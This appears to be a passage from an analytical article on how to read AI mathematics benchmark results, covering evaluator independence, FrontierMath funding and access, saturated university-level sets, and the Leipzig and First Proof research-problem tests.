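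Someone who needs formal proofs therefore has some reason to try Opus first, although it led by only six problems. The case for choosing Sol for final answers is stronger, and Sol also cost about a quarter as much per problem ($1.07 against $3.92).

### Who ran the test and who had seen it

OpenAI did not run MathArena's tests, but its models helped make the questions. For the September and October editions of BrokenArXiv, GPT-6.1 Sol did the automated work of finding and checking false statements. Sol's lead over Opus fell from 8.9 points in August, when GPT-6 Astra did this work, to 6.0 in September and 2.4 in October. If doing the work had helped Sol much, its lead should have grown.

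A reader has to take more on trust when a developer tests its own model. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions are unpublished. In its first round, in February 2026, participants ran their own systems. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people, and that the process fell short of a controlled evaluation. A result obtained this way reflects human judgement as well as the model, and it isn't comparable with a score from single attempts.

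FrontierMath has an independent evaluator, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owns the 300 problems it first commissioned, and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of o3. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have told them more.

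Epoch AI has described three safeguards. It may test any model on the problems and publish the results. It withholds from OpenAI the solutions to the 50 remaining problems, but not the questions. OpenAI also agreed verbally not to train on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

The withheld solutions are the most useful of these because they make it possible to check for an unfair advantage. Epoch AI made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro and found no significant difference. The verbal agreement is weaker because outsiders can't check it. It also covers only training, so a company with the answers could still try many versions of a model and announce the one that scored best.

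OpenAI's rivals don't have the same access, because Epoch AI can't share the commissioned problems without OpenAI's written permission. Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected FrontierMath when it came out in June 2026. So a model doesn't need that access to get a high score, though the access may still give OpenAI some advantage.

### How quickly a record expires

The best score on U-MATH's text problems was 63% in the first version of the paper, in December 2024. A later version, which included reasoning models, reported a best score of 93.1%. It also used a new judge, which raised the scores of the four models compared earlier by 5 to 10 points and so probably accounts for some of the 30-point gain. The remaining gain of about 20 points still makes a ranking from the first version useless for choosing a model.

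The claim that GPT-6.1 Sol is the best available model is also out of date. By 17 November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the direct successor to GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places Astra second on a general index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. MathArena's autumn results include none of these three models. GPT-6.1 Sol may still beat them on MathArena's questions, but establishing that would require a new test.

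The best model overall may not be the best at mathematics, so a general index can't establish which model leads in mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### Standings on the university-level sets

MathArena's current questions all come from research papers, so they don't directly test coursework. The team used to test models on problems from university competitions too, including the 2025 editions of the Putnam, the International Mathematics Competition and Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer contest. The official juries of the Putnam and the Schweitzer marked the models' solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired all three sets, along with other competition sets.

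For the main university-level sets, these are the best results from the papers discussed earlier:

| Set | Best result | Model | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-MATH, text problems | 93.1% | o1 (2024) | Yes |
| UGMathBench | 68.0% on average, 56.3% effective accuracy | o1-mini (2024) | Probably, but the result is too old to tell |
| QEDBench | 86.4% of proofs passed | Gemini 3.0 Pro (2025) | Close in some subjects |
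| AdvancedMathBench | 64.5 undergraduate, 48.9 qualifying examination | GPT-5.5 (2026) | No |
| FormalProofBench | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Not in March 2026 |

None of these results is for GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't show that it is better at university mathematics than its rivals. Running it on U-MATH would hardly help, because if Sol and Opus both scored about 97%, the difference between them would depend on a few problems, some of them faulty or wrongly marked. Scores on proof sets have more room to differ, but a fair comparison would need new runs and reliable grading.

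Sol is probably very good at coursework, given what much older models could do. No direct evidence shows that it is *better* at coursework than Opus, and for calculus any difference may be too small to matter.

### A hundred questions from 49 mathematicians

High scores on established benchmarks might not carry over to new problems. Two studies from June 2026 tested this with problems that mathematicians had just written or had not yet published, and their headline results look very different.

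*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians, most of them written at a three-day workshop in May. Each question had to have a single, hard-to-guess answer and a solution that used only publicly accessible research. One question is how many orderings of 20 numbers avoid two given patterns and have exactly 30 pairs in the wrong order.

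Five current models tried each submitted question, and it could go forward only if at most three of them answered correctly. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the models' answers by comparing them with the author's. The team then tested more models and allowed more attempts.

| Stage in 2026 | Attempts at each question | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, first trial | One by each of ten models | 44 | 41 |
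| May, repeated runs | 20 by each of three models | 75 | 16 |
| June | Three by each of two models that reason for longer | 88 | 2 |
| September | One by each of nine newer models or modes | 91 | 1 |

The headline result in June was that only two of the 100 questions remained unsolved, but a question counted as solved if at least one of 76 attempts was correct. GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once in 20 attempts at each, but only 52% of its attempts were correct, and it solved only 27 questions every time. Stump and colleagues could recognise a correct answer because they already had it, but a mathematician working on a question with no known answer would have to work out which of the attempts was right.

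The answer key also changed during the study. A review by language models led the authors to revise 12 questions and remove three. They later corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. These corrections may well be right, but a mistake in the key that matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answer would have been less likely to be noticed.

Better mathematics accounts for only part of the rise from 44 to 91 between May and September. The May trial did not allow web search or code, while nearly all the September runs allowed both. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search alone and 90 when it could also run code and had a higher effort setting. The questions had also been public since June, without their answers, and Stump and colleagues warn that this exposure may already have helped the September models. They treat the dated series of results as the finding, rather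 than any single score.

Coverage is another limit. Algebraic geometry appears in 36 of the questions, while only three involve analysis and one involves probability.

### Ten problems with unpublished proofs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) requires proofs instead of short answers. Mathematicians supplied ten problems from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. One problem is to prove that √3 is the limiting length-to-width ratio for a variant of the paper Möbius band. The mathematicians had tried their problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, using a service that did not retain the data, and none of these models solved any of the ten.

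First Proof ran the tests itself and gave each system 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help. Only publicly available models could take part. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the rules, so the best system in this test was the best of four entrants.

Thirty experts reviewed the 39 solutions, which were labelled with animal names to hide which system had written each one. At least two experts read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning that the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix any error without a second review.

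| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Howlett gives ProofCouncil's result as "six or seven" because some solutions were close to the pass mark, but according to the published decisions it passed six problems. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one problem because OpenAI's service kept returning errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it is built on, passed that problem, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other one. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed that problem too. This is a reasonable guess about ProofCouncil's ability, but its result is still six.

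The UCLA harness passed no more problems than the plain model and cost about 40 times as much. But the test has only ten problems, so one lucky or unlucky proof changes a score by ten points, and the results don't establish the order of the top three systems.

### Why the two results look so different

The figure of 98 of 100 includes every question that any model has ever answered correctly, while the six of ten on First Proof is one system's result with a single submission per problem. Counting the problems solved by any system raises the First Proof figure to seven of ten.

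GPT-5.5 Pro, which took both tests, was right in 79% of its attempts in Leipzig but passed only five of the ten First Proof problems. The choice of problems could explain most of this gap. Strong models had failed all ten First Proof problems before the test, whereas at least one model had solved 59 of the Leipzig questions in the first trial.

Suppose GPT-5.5 Pro answered those 59 questions correctly in all three of its attempts, for 177 correct answers. It had 237 in total, so the other 60 came from its 123 attempts at the 41 harder questions. That is a success rate of 49%, almost the same as its five out of ten on First Proof. The true rate on the harder questions is higher if it ever failed one of the 59, and ten problems are too few to give the match much weight. Still, the two studies' results for this model may be much more consistent than their headlines imply.

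What a state-of-the-art result establishes also depends on whether the benchmark requires a proof. One First Proof problem was to prove or disprove that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. The statement is true, but the referees rejected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof because it misused a published theorem at the crucial step. Leipzig's rules compare only the answer, so "true" would have been enough, although the rules are meant to exclude questions that are so easy to guess.

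### The October round

First Proof held another round in October 2026 with ten new problems. First Proof (2026) announced in *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark* that ProofCouncil passed nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Costs also fell, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra.

The announcement says that both improved by two problems, which is true of ProofCouncil only if its June result counts as seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also advises against pooling the rounds, because the problems and the scoring changed. In October, a wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank one received zero. Anthropic's system, Siege, left five problems blank and passed three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted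 Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol only as one of two models in a system called MerLean. The other, GPT-6 Astra, passed seven problems alone, while MerLean passed four. The difference could be partly luck, but it shows why a system's result is poor evidence about the models inside it. Sol's lead on MathArena has therefore not yet been tested directly on new proofs marked by experts.

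### A mathematician's work

Passing First Proof also requires less than a mathematician's job does. Under the June rules, referees could not fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad writing or missing citations. ProofCouncil's solution to the Möbius band problem followed a published paper line by line in places, down to its labels, without citing it. The solution passed, though a journal would probably have rejected it at once.

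The October referees scored these qualities separately. They found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

Both rounds also gave the systems a problem to solve. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving results, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Dekoninck and colleagues tried something closer to open-ended work by giving four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to choose a topic and write a post for MathArena's blog. The posts by OpenAI's Sol and Astra were technically strong but too long and specialised for their readers. Only the post by Anthropic's Opus was both very relevant and insightful, and it still needed editing.

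A student's assigned work is much closer to what benchmarks measure. A model that solves more than 90% of U-MATH's text problems can do most calculus homework, whether or not it has the top score. The benchmark doesn't measure how well the model would help a student learn calculus.

The most direct evidence about research ability comes from open problems outside benchmarks, since solving such problems is part of a mathematician's work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%, and 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs.

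Those 372 came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model, which fully solved about 6% of them. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead fixed its list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and each AI had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. The two success rates are much closer than the results make them sound, and chance could easily account for a gap of about 3 points with only 68 problems.
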